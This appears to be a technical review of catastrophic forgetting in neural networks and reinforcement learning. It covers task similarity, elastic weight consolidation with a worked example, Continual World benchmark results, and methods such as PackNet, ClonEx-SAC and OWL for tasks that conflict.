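Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found that forgetting peaked similarly in small networks with a hidden layer. A fixed "teacher" network defined each task by labelling random inputs, and a "student" network learned to reproduce the labels. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, so the student had room to learn both tasks. The student forgot most when the two teachers' input weights partly overlapped, and less when they were identical or at right angles.

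*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) explains this by how training uses the hidden units. If the second task is similar to the first, training tends to reuse the unit that already serves the first task and adjust it only slightly. If the second task is very different, training tends to use the spare unit and leave the first one alone. At intermediate similarity, training still reuses the old unit but has to change it a great deal.

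Measured forgetting also depends on when it is measured. In larger networks, Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of the hidden features and of the output weights independently. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical output weights, while forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical. Even an identical second task can temporarily disturb the old skill, because the student starts it with a fresh set of output weights. This can't explain Graham's high figures for near-identical graphs, since the table has no output layer to replace.

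### When the peak disappears

The explanation based on reusing units assumes that each hidden unit specialises in part of a task. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, show that specialisation depends strongly on the network's initial weights. In networks that don't specialise, forgetting is greatest when the tasks differ most and falls steadily as they become more similar. A table is extremely specialised in this sense, because each entry serves one exit from one junction.

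The peak also depends on how many more weights the model has than the task needs. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied linear regression in which the second task is a copy of the first with some of its input dimensions randomly rotated. The share of dimensions that rotate, s, ranges from 0 for identical tasks to 1 for the least similar. If the model has far more weights than the task needs, the worst-case expected forgetting is s²(1 − s)², on a scale that adjusts for the size of the data and the solution. This peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions rotate. If the model has only just enough weights, forgetting is 2s, which keeps rising until s = 1.

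Two random lines in a plane are 45° apart on average, the angle at which forgetting is greatest in the two-task model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random lines are almost always close to 90° apart, where forgetting is small. A random change therefore makes two tasks nearly independent only if the model has many spare dimensions.

Goldfarb and colleagues checked this with neural networks that read handwritten digits. The second task shuffled the pixels in a central square of each 28 × 28 image. A network with 400 hidden units forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, which is between a third and three quarters of the image. In a network with 20 hidden units, a complete shuffle caused about as much forgetting as a partial one. Width doesn't always have much effect, though. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the number of weights in their image classifiers by a factor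 of about ten, and forgetting hardly changed.

More recent results do not all show a peak. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned an initial classification task, then four others, then a final one that shared some of its classes with the first. The fewer classes the first and final tasks shared, the more the network forgot. The paper also derives upper bounds on forgetting that never fall as tasks become less similar, but forgetting itself can fall even when such a bound does not. Evron and colleagues attribute an earlier, opposite conclusion, that similar tasks carry the greater risk, to a bound that was too loose. The experiment is stronger evidence against a peak, but tasks with no classes in common may still share many features, as the tests with animals and objects showed. Its least similar tasks may therefore not have been different enough for forgetting to start falling.

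*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a language model, which forgot more old facts when the new facts it learned were more similar to them. Learning that an invented place called Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. When random identifier strings replaced the invented names, the model forgot at most 4 percentage points of its old facts, even after learning a million new ones.

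The difference may lie in the correct answers, as it did in the robot tasks of Du and colleagues. In the language model, the names became more alike while the answers stayed different. When Ramasesh and colleagues blended two tasks, the labels became more alike along with the images, and forgetting fell again once the tasks were similar enough. A single number for task similarity, like Graham's distance, doesn't separate similarity in the inputs from similarity in the answers.

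### Related tasks in deep reinforcement learning

Graham suggested repeating the study with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Speckmann and Eimer, 2025) provides some evidence from deep reinforcement learning, although it compares related and unrelated tasks without a graded scale between them. Speckmann and Eimer trained the policy on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, using PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm.

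In the first experiment, the agent trained on SimpleCrossing, where it has to find its way past walls to a goal, until it succeeded in 80% of tests. It then trained in an empty room until its success rate on SimpleCrossing fell to 10% or less, and the cycle was repeated. The agent lost the skill every time, although the empty room also requires it to reach a goal. In six of ten runs, the loss took longer with each cycle. In the other four, the agent kept forgetting at a fairly regular pace.

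Speckmann and Eimer then alternated the empty room with one task from a related pair, and tested the agent on both tasks in the pair. One pair was Unlock, in which the agent must open a locked door, and DoorKey, in which it must also reach a goal on the other side. Performance on the two rose and fell together, even though the agent practised only one. Practising Unlock helped with DoorKey more than the reverse.

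The other pair was more lopsided, as practice on GoToDoor somewhat improved performance on GoToObject, but practice on GoToObject had no clear effect on GoToDoor. These experiments show that practising a related task can support a skill, but they don't test whether an agent that has mastered one task keeps it while fine-tuning on the other. They do suggest that the order of training matters. Neither Graham's distance nor the angle between two linear tasks can capture this, because both are the same in either direction.

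## Atari games and robot-arm tasks learned one after another

The MiniGrid tasks take place in similar rooms, with the same walls and goals, but two Atari games have no screens in common. Their state overlap is therefore zero, and they can't require different actions in the same state. If training on one game destroys the skill at another, the cause must lie in the weights that the games share.

### Ten games in one network

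Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained one network on ten Atari games in turn and introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to limit the forgetting. They drew the games at random from 19 that a deep Q-network (DQN) can learn to play at human level when trained on that game alone. A DQN estimates the value of each action from the screen. The agent played each game for a long stretch before switching, and returned to the same games several times. After each stretch, the researchers tested it on all ten. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of games and four random seeds for each set.

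Each of the ten games is scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total is 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, the agent learned several games, and it began to outscore the plain agent once it returned to games that EWC already protected. It still scored less than ten separate networks trained on one game each. A low total can reflect either forgetting or failure to learn, so it doesn't measure retention exactly. But a DQN can master each game in the pool when trained on it alone, so forgetting probably explains most of the shortfall under plain training.

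EWC achieved this with help from other parts of the system. The network had about four times as many weights as a standard DQN. Each layer also had a few game-specific parameters that scaled and shifted each unit's output, so the network could behave somewhat differently in each game even with shared main weights. Each game had its own replay buffer. A separate program identified the current game by modelling each game's pixels and choosing the model that best fit recent screens. Replacing this program's guesses with the true game label improved the score only modestly, so recognising the game was not the main difficulty.

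### Deriving EWC from Bayes' rule

EWC treats learning as finding the most probable weights θ given the data. D_A is the data from the original task, and D_B is the data from the new one. The loss on a task is the negative log-probability of its data given θ.

1. By Bayes' rule, and assuming the two datasets are independent given the weights, log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant. The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The second is the posterior after the original task, and it contains everything the old data can contribute.
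2. The exact posterior is intractable for a deep network, so EWC approximates it near θ*, the weights at the end of the original task. If θ* is a peak of the posterior, the slope there is zero, and the leading term is quadratic: log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)(θⱼ − θ*ⱼ). Here H holds the second derivatives of the negative log-posterior. This amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ*.
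3. EWC uses the Fisher information matrix in place of H. Near a minimum of the loss it matches the second derivatives, but computing it takes only first derivatives.
4. A network with a million weights would have a trillion entries in this matrix, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. For a policy, the entry for weight i is Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θᵢ)²], which is large if a small change in the weight strongly affects the action probabilities.
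5. Reversing the signs gives the loss to minimise on the new task, with λ added to set how much the original task counts:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets unimportant ones move freely. Training no longer requires the old data, but it does require the old weights and their importance values.

### EWC in the apple game

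In the apple game with c = 0.5, pre-training on the walk home (logit cw + b) ends at w = −1.18 and b = −2.36. The agent then steps left with probability 95% on that walk. The new task is the walk to the apple (logit −cw + b).

For a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, each Fisher entry is p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the logit. The slope is c for w and 1 for b, so F_w = 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.012 and F_b = 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.048. A change in b therefore incurs four times the penalty of an equal change in w.

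Suppose the agent now trains only on the walk to the apple, until it steps right with probability 95%. At the minimum of the EWC loss, the gradients of the new task's loss and the penalty are equal and opposite for each weight. The changes in w and b are therefore proportional to −c/F_w and 1/F_b, so w falls by 2 for every 1 that b rises. These changes cancel exactly in the old logit.

| | w | b | Steps right, to the apple | Steps left, on the way home |
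|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −1.18 | −2.36 | 15% | 95% |
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.06 | 1.41 | 95% | 53% |
| EWC | −5.89 | 0.00 | 95% | 95% |

If the new loss is the negative log-probability of stepping right, λ = 0.45 produces the last row. An L2 penalty, which penalizes changes to every weight equally, would lead to the same weights as plain fine-tuning if it was weak enough to allow 95% on the new task. A stronger one would preserve more of the old skill only by preventing the agent from learning the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this trade-off in a network that learned to read handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in different ways. With an L2 penalty, the network forgot the first shuffle less but couldn't learn the second properly, whereas with EWC it learned both.

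### Where the approximation fails

EWC's perfect result in the apple game depends on the particular observations. The old behaviour depends only on cw + b, so the full Fisher matrix would penalise only changes in this sum. EWC's diagonal approximation penalises changes to each weight separately, even when they cancel out in the sum.

If the observation on the way to the apple were 0 instead of −0.5, the new logit would be b alone, and b would have to rise by 5.30 for the agent to step right with probability 95%. With the full matrix, w could fall by 10.6 without penalty, which would leave the agent's behavior on the walk home unchanged. The diagonal version penalizes any change in w, so w would stay where it is, and the probability of stepping left on the way home would drop from 95% to 9%.

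The approximation is also local, because EWC computes the importance of each weight at a single point. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.048 for a policy that is 95% sure of its action but only 0.001 for one that is 99.9% sure. Even with the full matrix, the penalty for making the policy choose at random would be 0.21λ for the first policy and only 0.02λ for the second. The more confident policy is therefore less protected against losing its skill entirely.

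Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal Fisher approximation by adding noise to the weights of an agent that had learned one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the diagonal contains useful information. But noise restricted to directions that are completely irrelevant according to the Fisher matrix did as much damage as the concentrated noise, when it should have done none. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights, and that this is probably its main limitation.

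In their digit experiments with EWC, when two tasks differed only in how they shuffled an 8 × 8 square of pixels, the network used much the same weights for both in every layer. When the square was 26 × 26, it used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, presumably because both tasks had the same ten digits as outputs.

*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) hypothesizes that even within a single game, the weights that suit different contexts overlap little, although Pong is an exception with considerable overlap. It adds that methods that use penalties or expand the network often require information about which context the agent is in.

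### Ten jobs for a robot arm

*Continual World* uses tasks that are more closely related than Atari games. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks, including hammering, closing a tap, pulling an object with a stick and unplugging a peg. It trains on each for a million steps, with the objects in random positions. This sequence is called CW10, and CW20 runs it twice. The researchers picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and ordered them so that the benefit of one task to the next varied widely.

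The network receives 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper, one or two objects and the goal. These numbers don't identify the task, so the same 12 could describe a tap in one task and a window in another. An Atari screen, by contrast, clearly shows which game is being played. To separate the tasks, the network has a different output layer, or head, for each one, on top of four shared hidden layers. It is trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, and the researchers empty the replay buffer before each new task.

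Besides forgetting and final success, the benchmark measures forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on learning a new one. If A is the average success rate during training on a task and A₀ is the same average for a network trained from scratch, forward transfer is (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀). For example, if earlier training raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6, forward transfer is 0.2. A negative value means earlier training slowed learning.

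With plain fine-tuning, average success at the end of the twenty-task CW20 sequence was 5%, about what a policy would score if it had mastered one task and forgotten the rest. Average success immediately after training on each task had been about 78%, so the policy retained roughly 6% of its earlier performance. Forgetting reached 99 percentage points on pushing an object back but only 54 on placing an object on a shelf, which the policy had learned less well. Training on later tasks did not change the output heads for earlier tasks, so the forgetting came from changes in the shared layers.

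### Penalties, gradient constraints and replay

The researchers compared plain fine-tuning with several ways of protecting performance on the old tasks. L2 and EWC work as in the apple game. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) uses the same kind of penalty as EWC but measures a weight's importance by how much it affects the size of the network's output, without using probabilities.

A-GEM instead stores data from earlier tasks and computes two gradients at each step, g for the new task and g_old for the stored data. If their inner product is negative, A-GEM replaces g with g − [(g · g_old)/(g_old · g_old)] g_old. This replacement is orthogonal to g_old, like the protective update in the apple game. The replay method keeps all experience from every task and trains on it alongside the new data.

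The table gives results for CW20. Success just after training is the final success rate plus the forgetting.

| Method | Success just after training | Success at the end | Retention | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78% | 5% | 6% | 0.20 |
| L2 | 45% | 43% | 96% | −0.71 |
| EWC | 62% | 60% | 97% | −0.17 |
| MAS | 51% | 51% | 100% | −0.52 |
| A-GEM | 78% | 7% | 9% | 0.13 |
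| Replay of all data | 19% | 12% | 63% | −1.34 |
| PackNet | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0.19 |

L2 came close to PackNet on retention, but its policy learned little and so had little to forget. The penalties protected the old tasks largely by limiting how well the policy learned new ones. EWC limited new learning less than L2 did, as its unequal weighting of parameters would suggest.

EWC also benefited from the separate heads. When the researchers used a single head and supplied the task label as an input, EWC's forgetting on CW10 rose from 3 points to 14. Plain fine-tuning forgot slightly less with the single head, 68 points instead of 74. EWC's final average success rate also depended on task order. It was 53% over 20 random orders of CW10, compared with 66% in the standard order.

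It is surprising that A-GEM and replay failed, since methods that use old data work well in supervised learning. Giving A-GEM ten times as much stored data per task did not help. The researchers suspect that gradients in reinforcement learning are too noisy for A-GEM's constraint to work, and that both methods also suffer from restricting the critic, which the penalties and PackNet did not do. Larger training batches raised replay's final success from at most 5% to between 10% and 15%, still far below the penalties.

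### Reserving weights for each task

Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, avoid forgetting by giving each task its own network. Each new network takes input from the hidden layers of the earlier ones, but training it doesn't change them. The drawback is that every new task adds another network.

PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik introduced for image classifiers in 2018, applies the same idea inside one network of fixed size. In CW20, it works as follows:

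1. Train on a task with all the weights that are still free.
2. Keep the most important weights for that task, equal to 5% of the network, and prune the rest.
3. Retrain the kept weights for 100,000 steps on data already collected, to recover the performance lost in pruning.
4. Freeze them, and use the remaining weights for the next task.

The arm's network has 256 × 256 = 65,536 connections between one hidden layer and the next, so each task's 5% share is about 3,277 connections. Later tasks can use the frozen weights but not change them. Half of the connections are frozen after ten tasks and all of them after twenty, so choosing the share requires knowing the number of tasks in advance.

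PackNet also must be told which task it is performing so that it can select the right head and ignore weights that belong to later tasks. Recording which weights belong to which task increases storage by up to 50%, and training takes about 15% longer than plain fine-tuning. In the second half of CW20, PackNet reserves new weights for tasks it has already learned, and its forward transfer falls from 0.21 to 0.17 instead of rising.

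Even so, PackNet outperformed a network trained on all ten tasks at once, which reached only 65% even after the researchers rescaled the rewards to make the tasks comparable. On a longer sequence of 30 tasks, PackNet finished at 70% and EWC at 44%. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) criticize this kind of result more broadly in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. They argue that task labels and boundaries give the agent information it may not have in the real world, and that replaying all past data or keeping a separate model for each task only shifts the difficulty to storage, capacity or computation.

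### Actor, critic and exploration

*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to the benchmark, examined what an agent gains by carrying over parts of SAC from one task to the next. The researchers trained on all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks, including each task followed by itself. Starting the second task with the old critic gave an average forward transfer of 0.20, and starting with the old actor gave 0.06. Using the old policy to collect the first 10,000 steps of data, instead of acting at random, gave 0.09. Combining all three gave 0.35, the sum of the separate effects.

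Transferring the critic helped the most, but freezing it also did the most harm. When the researchers froze all of its hidden layers and trained only the head, forward transfer fell to −1.29 and was negative for every pair. Freezing only the last two hidden layers did little harm, while freezing the first two gave a forward transfer of −0.36. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if early layers learn general features and only later layers need to adapt, a common explanation of transfer in image recognition.

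Penalties on the critic caused similar damage. With EWC on the actor alone, success on CW10 was 66%. Adding a very weak EWC penalty to the critic made little difference, but success fell to 27% at a strength of 1 and to 11% at the highest strengths. Success declined in the same way when L2 or behavioural cloning was applied to the critic.

One reason is that protecting the critic brings little benefit. SAC uses the critic only in training, so once the arm has learned to close the tap, it can do so without the critic. The researchers suggest a possible second reason, which is that the critic's training is very sensitive to bias. Its targets include its own estimates for later states, discounted by 0.99 per step, so errors accumulate. If a penalty pushed every target up by 0.01, the estimates could end up too high by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The actor then learns to choose actions whose value the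 critic overestimates.

In the follow-up, the researchers also stored 10,000 observations at the end of each task, along with the actor's outputs for them. During later tasks, they penalised the KL divergence between the current and stored outputs. This form of behavioural cloning reached 83% on CW20 with 2 points of forgetting, while replaying all past experience through the ordinary SAC updates reached only 9%, so having data from the old states was not enough to preserve the skill. Cloning trained the actor directly to reproduce its old outputs in those states, whereas replay trained it through a critic that had to learn the values for every task at once.

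The researchers then combined behavioural cloning with better exploration in a method called ClonEx-SAC. At the start of each task, it tries all the old heads and collects the first data with the one that earns the highest return. It reached 87% on CW20, with forward transfer of 0.54. Much of that gain may depend on the second half of the sequence, where one of the old heads has already been trained on the same task. On CW10, which has no repeats, adding this exploration raised the success rate of behavioural cloning only from 84% to 86%.

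### The same methods in 2025 and 2026

The advice to leave the critic alone applies only to agents with an actor. A DQN has no actor and chooses actions by comparing its value estimates, so if it loses those estimates, it loses its policy. *Don't Forget the Critic* tested DQNs on three sequences of five tasks, each repeated four times. Its method stores the network's value estimates for some states and actions and penalises later departures from them. In a sequence of small dungeon rooms, the method produced average returns of 0.87 to 0.94 on the five tasks, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for EWC and 0.51 to 0.83 for PackNet.

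The penalty applied from the start of training, and the agent kept refreshing the stored values for the task it was practising. Without these changes, some runs failed entirely on the first room, probably because the penalty held the network to bad early estimates. The choice of baseline also mattered, because Double DQN, a common variant that reduces overestimation, matched or beat EWC on all five rooms without any protection against forgetting. The tasks in each sequence were also closely related, so the results don't show how well the method would work on ten unrelated Atari games.

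Recent results for PackNet on the robot tasks vary widely. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no forgetting on CW10 but an average success rate of 29%, against 83% in the original benchmark. The 29% estimate is uncertain because it comes from three random seeds, but such a large gap probably also reflects differences in the set-up, possibly in the simulator. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that the original benchmark used a version of the robot tasks with faulty reward functions, which were fixed in a later version. The later version also gives the network 39 numbers instead of 12, so success rates from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

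*Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) lists PackNet at 83% on CW10 and 80% on CW20, the same as the 2021 figures. A newer method, SSDE, reaches 95% and 87%. The paper's own method trains separate teacher policies, then teaches a single student to copy them. On CW20, its final success rate is higher than those of SSDE and ClonEx-SAC, and its backward transfer is close to zero. The comparison is uneven because the student learns from teachers that have already mastered the tasks, and the paper doesn't claim that total practice is equal.

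Most recent evidence suggests that EWC only partly protects against forgetting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) found that EWC reduced forgetting in a policy trained with PPO but didn't preserve the earlier performance, and that tuning its settings made no significant difference. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) added safety limits to the problem, including in a version of Continual World where the arm must not tip over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally failed to preserve both the old skills and safe behaviour, and EWC-style penalties only partly helped.

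*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together, compared EWC with a variant called online EWC on sequences of 20 tasks. Online EWC had higher forward transfer at every difficulty level, but it forgot more as difficulty increased, while ordinary EWC forgot less. In a test with up to 100 tasks, performance declined gradually as the sequence grew.

Some of EWC's poor results may come from the way it estimates how important each weight is. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) compares the original with a revised version on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, without storing any old images. In a test that introduced the classes in five steps, the original averaged 33% accuracy and the revision 64%. The comparison covers only image classification, so it is unclear how much the revision would help a reinforcement-learning policy.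 Researchers have also applied the original to simulated parking and NetHack, and a related Fisher-based method to language models.

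## Different goals in the same rooms

An Atari screen shows which game is being played, so one network can in principle learn to play all ten. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) studied tasks without that clue. In one of their illustrations, an agent always starts on the same square of a four-room floor plan, but the goal is in the room below in one task and in the room to the left in the other. Nothing in view shows which goal will earn the reward, so the starting square looks the same in both tasks even though each requires a different move.

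### Why one policy cannot do both

Suppose task A requires a left turn at a junction, task B requires a right turn, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. The policy's only input is the current state, which is the same in both tasks. If the policy turns left with probability p, it succeeds at A with probability p and at B with probability at most 1 − p, so the two success rates sum to at most 1. This limit holds regardless of training, so a bigger network, a better optimiser or a complete archive of task A's data wouldn't raise it.

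Longer tasks punish compromise more heavily. With five such junctions in a row and the same p at each, the success rates are p⁵ and (1 − p)⁵:

| Chance of turning left | Success on A | Success on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 16% |
| 95% | 77% | 0% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A policy gets the best average success rate by committing to one task and abandoning the other. Plain fine-tuning on B also pushes the policy towards abandoning A. A policy with memory could choose a task at random at the first junction and keep to it, which would give 50% success on each. For the two success rates to add up to more than 100%, it needs information about which task it faces, either from outside or from something that happens during the episode.

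Value-based methods have the same limit. Suppose the left exit is worth 0.9 in task A and 0 in task B, and the values are reversed for the right exit. A network that minimises squared error on an equal mix of the two tasks learns the mean, 0.45, for each exit, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

### Contradiction or forgetting

Kessler and colleagues call this conflict "interference", but it differs from the interference caused by shared weights. Although extra weights could in principle stop an update in one state from disturbing another, they can't make a policy turn both ways at the same junction.

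Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, use driving to explain the difference between conflicting tasks and forgetting. Learning to drive on the left may be hard while also learning to drive on the right, because the tasks are incompatible, whereas someone who learns to drive and then stops for years forgets how. To tell the two problems apart, the researchers train networks on three first-person maze tasks separately, together, and one after another. If the tasks conflict, one network that learns them all together should do worse than three separate networks. If the problem is forgetting, a network that learns them one after another should do worse than one that learns them together.

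On one of the tasks, the average score over all of training was 29.2 with separate networks, 32.4 with simultaneous training and 18.0 with sequential training. The other two tasks also showed no loss from simultaneous training and a large loss from sequential training. The tasks didn't conflict, so the network could have kept its skills. Rolnick and colleagues' method, CLEAR, mixes new and stored experience in equal parts and penalises departures from the old outputs. It raised the sequential score from 18.0 to 31.4 without task labels.

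Such protection fails when the tasks contradict each other. Kessler and colleagues trained a network on images that each contained two different handwritten digits. The first task was to name the top-left digit, and the second was to name the bottom-right one. With a single output head, the network forgot the first task almost completely, even when EWC or another established method was used to protect it. This was almost unavoidable, because the two digits always differed and so every correct answer to the second task was wrong for the first. The network learned both tasks when each had its own output head.

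Forgetting is sometimes appropriate. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, distinguish "virtual drift", which brings new inputs but leaves the old answers valid, from "real drift", which changes the right answer for old inputs. They argue that a model should not preserve both of two contradictory concepts. This makes sense if the old answer is obsolete, but in the four rooms both goals remain in use, so the policy has to identify which one applies.

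### How OWL works

Kessler and colleagues' method, OWL, gives each task its own output head on top of shared layers, as in *Continual World*. One head can favour moving down and another moving left, given the same features. When a task ends, OWL empties the replay buffer so that the next head never trains on the previous task's rewards. It also uses EWC to penalise changes to the shared layers, since every head depends on them.

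During training OWL knows which task it is on, but at test time it has to choose a head by itself. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best machine by trying them:

1. All heads start with equal probability.
2. The agent draws a head at random according to the current probabilities and takes one action with it.
3. It compares the head's value estimate with the reward it received plus the head's discounted estimate for the next state. The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error.
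4. The head earns a score, which is higher for a smaller error. The agent divides the score by the probability of drawing that head, which compensates heads that it seldom tries, and adds the result to the head's running total.
5. An exponential function turns the totals into new probabilities, and the next step begins.

The idea is that a head trained on the current task should predict its rewards better than the others do.

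### Pendulums and mazes

The cleanest test used a pendulum, with one task rewarding the agent for holding it at +90° and the other for holding it at −90°. Training switched between the tasks every 20,000 steps, and each task had three turns. An agent with a single policy and a shared replay buffer settled at 0°, which was wrong for both tasks. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target, as in the standard pendulum task, 0° is the best single angle for the two tasks combined, because the average squared distance is 8,100 there and 16,200 at either target. OWL performed nearly as well as two separately trained policies when it was told the task, and slightly worse when it chose the head itself.

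The other tests used mazes from MiniGrid. In SimpleCrossing, each level has one wall in a different position, and the agent sees only a small area around it, so two levels can look identical at the start. After three rounds of training on three levels, with a million steps per visit, median success was 1.00 for OWL when it was given the task identity, 0.86 when it selected its own heads, and 0.00 for shared replay. Kessler and colleagues then used five levels, and another set of five in which two had locked doors. The table gives median success over ten runs.

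| Method | Five single-wall levels | Three single-wall, two locked-door |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with one shared head and buffer | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, told the task | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, choosing its own head | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without EWC, told the task | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Replay with a head and buffer for each task | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Replay gave both the best and the worst results, so replay itself wasn't the problem. It worked when each level had its own head and buffer, which kept one level's data from training another level's outputs.

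OWL also shows ordinary forgetting. Even with the correct head, which removes the contradiction between goals, it reached only 0.85 on the single-wall levels, and 0.45 without EWC. Training on later levels had changed the shared layers, so the old heads no longer matched them.

The mazes are weaker evidence of contradiction than the pendulum. Their walls differ, so the levels overlap in what the agent sees at a given moment but not in their full states. A single policy that looked for the wall before choosing a route might solve all five. The shared-replay results also varied widely. On the single-wall levels, the median was 0.01 but the upper quartile was 0.61, so the median alone understates how well the method sometimes worked.

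### Choosing the wrong head

On the single-wall levels, having to choose a head lowered median success from 0.85 to 0.59. The bandit did little better than choosing a head at random at every step. Kessler and colleagues call its advantage statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.06, and on the mixed levels they found no significant difference. Choosing the head with the highest value estimate failed, which isn't surprising, because a high estimate may be wrong.

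Random choice did surprisingly well. With five junctions, as in the table of success rates, switching at random between two perfect heads would succeed 3% of the time. Wrong turns must matter less in MiniGrid, probably because the agent can usually walk back from them.

TD error also doesn't always identify the task. If two tasks differ only in the location of a distant goal, the wrong head's error can stay low until the agent reaches that head's goal square and finds it empty. Kessler and colleagues note that heads for tasks with rare rewards may have smaller errors in general, so the bandit could pick them too often. On an unfamiliar level with five walls, all the heads had large errors and the bandit chose almost at random. Even so, OWL solved up to 40% of 100 unseen single-wall levels, about four times as many as shared replay.

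A policy with memory can instead infer the task from its history. In *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022) added a recurrent network, which summarises past states, actions and rewards, to an agent that replays old data. On two sequences of robot-arm tasks, one of them CW10, this agent outperformed the other methods they tested, including some that received a task label or had a separate head for each task. They didn't compare it with PackNet. Memory helps only once the history contains information about the task, so it can't help an agent whose first move is irreversible.

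### What separate heads cost

In the maze network, the shared layers have about 23,500 weights and each head has about 800, so a new task adds little more than 3%. Finding the right head is a bigger problem than storing them all. A test episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent with 100 heads and no information about which to use could try each one only about once.

OWL also needs a signal during training when one task ends and the next begins, because it then adds a head, empties the buffer and computes the penalty. If the goal shifts gradually, there is no such moment. Kessler and colleagues leave detecting task changes to future work. A later review, *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that progress without task labels has been limited, mainly because task changes are hard to recognise. Meinert and colleagues nevertheless set the field the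 goal of building an agent that learns without being given task labels or boundaries, even when conditions change gradually or old ones return.

### Telling the policy its goal

The simplest remedy is to include the goal in the policy's input, as a label, a set of coordinates or a written instruction. The same junction then produces a different input for goal A than for goal B, so a single policy can always turn left for one and right for the other. Coordinates and instructions can also describe goals the policy was never trained on, whereas a new head starts untrained.

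A task label removes the contradiction between the goals, but training on one can still interfere with the other. In the apple game, the agent's only observation was in effect a task label, yet plain fine-tuning could ruin its ability to walk home.

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a deep network. Their agent steers a point around an arena to collect and merge objects, and its input includes the object it has to make. When the first round of training covered a single recipe and its simpler parts, a second round on 1,000 new recipes lowered success on the original recipe by about 0.8, but when the first round covered 1,000 recipes, success on them hardly changed. This may be because a policy trained on very few goals gains little from using the goal input, so training it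 on a new goal also changes its behavior on the old ones.

Separate heads don't prevent interference either, as plain fine-tuning on CW20 showed. In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will respond to actions, on sequences of robot-arm tasks. They froze each task's heads after training on that task. In one comparison, they also trained the layers that process camera images on demonstrations of every task, then froze them. Fine-tuning the remaining shared layers still lowered scores on earlier tasks by 35 points, on a scale where 100 is a scripted expert's score. A modular model that also froze its old prediction modules lost only 4 points.

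If the goal is available, feeding it to a shared network may work better than giving each goal its own head. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) gave a network a learned vector for each of nine humanoid-robot tasks. This network outperformed one with separate heads at every size they tried, and it used fewer weights. But they trained on all the tasks together, so the comparison doesn't measure forgetting.

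Seth and colleagues provide some evidence by training an agent on ten sets of tasks in sequence, in a grid world where the goal is again visible. With the most varied sets and a shared head, success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 while the agent trained on the other nine. With separate heads there was no such benefit, and success dropped to about 0.1 whenever a new set began.

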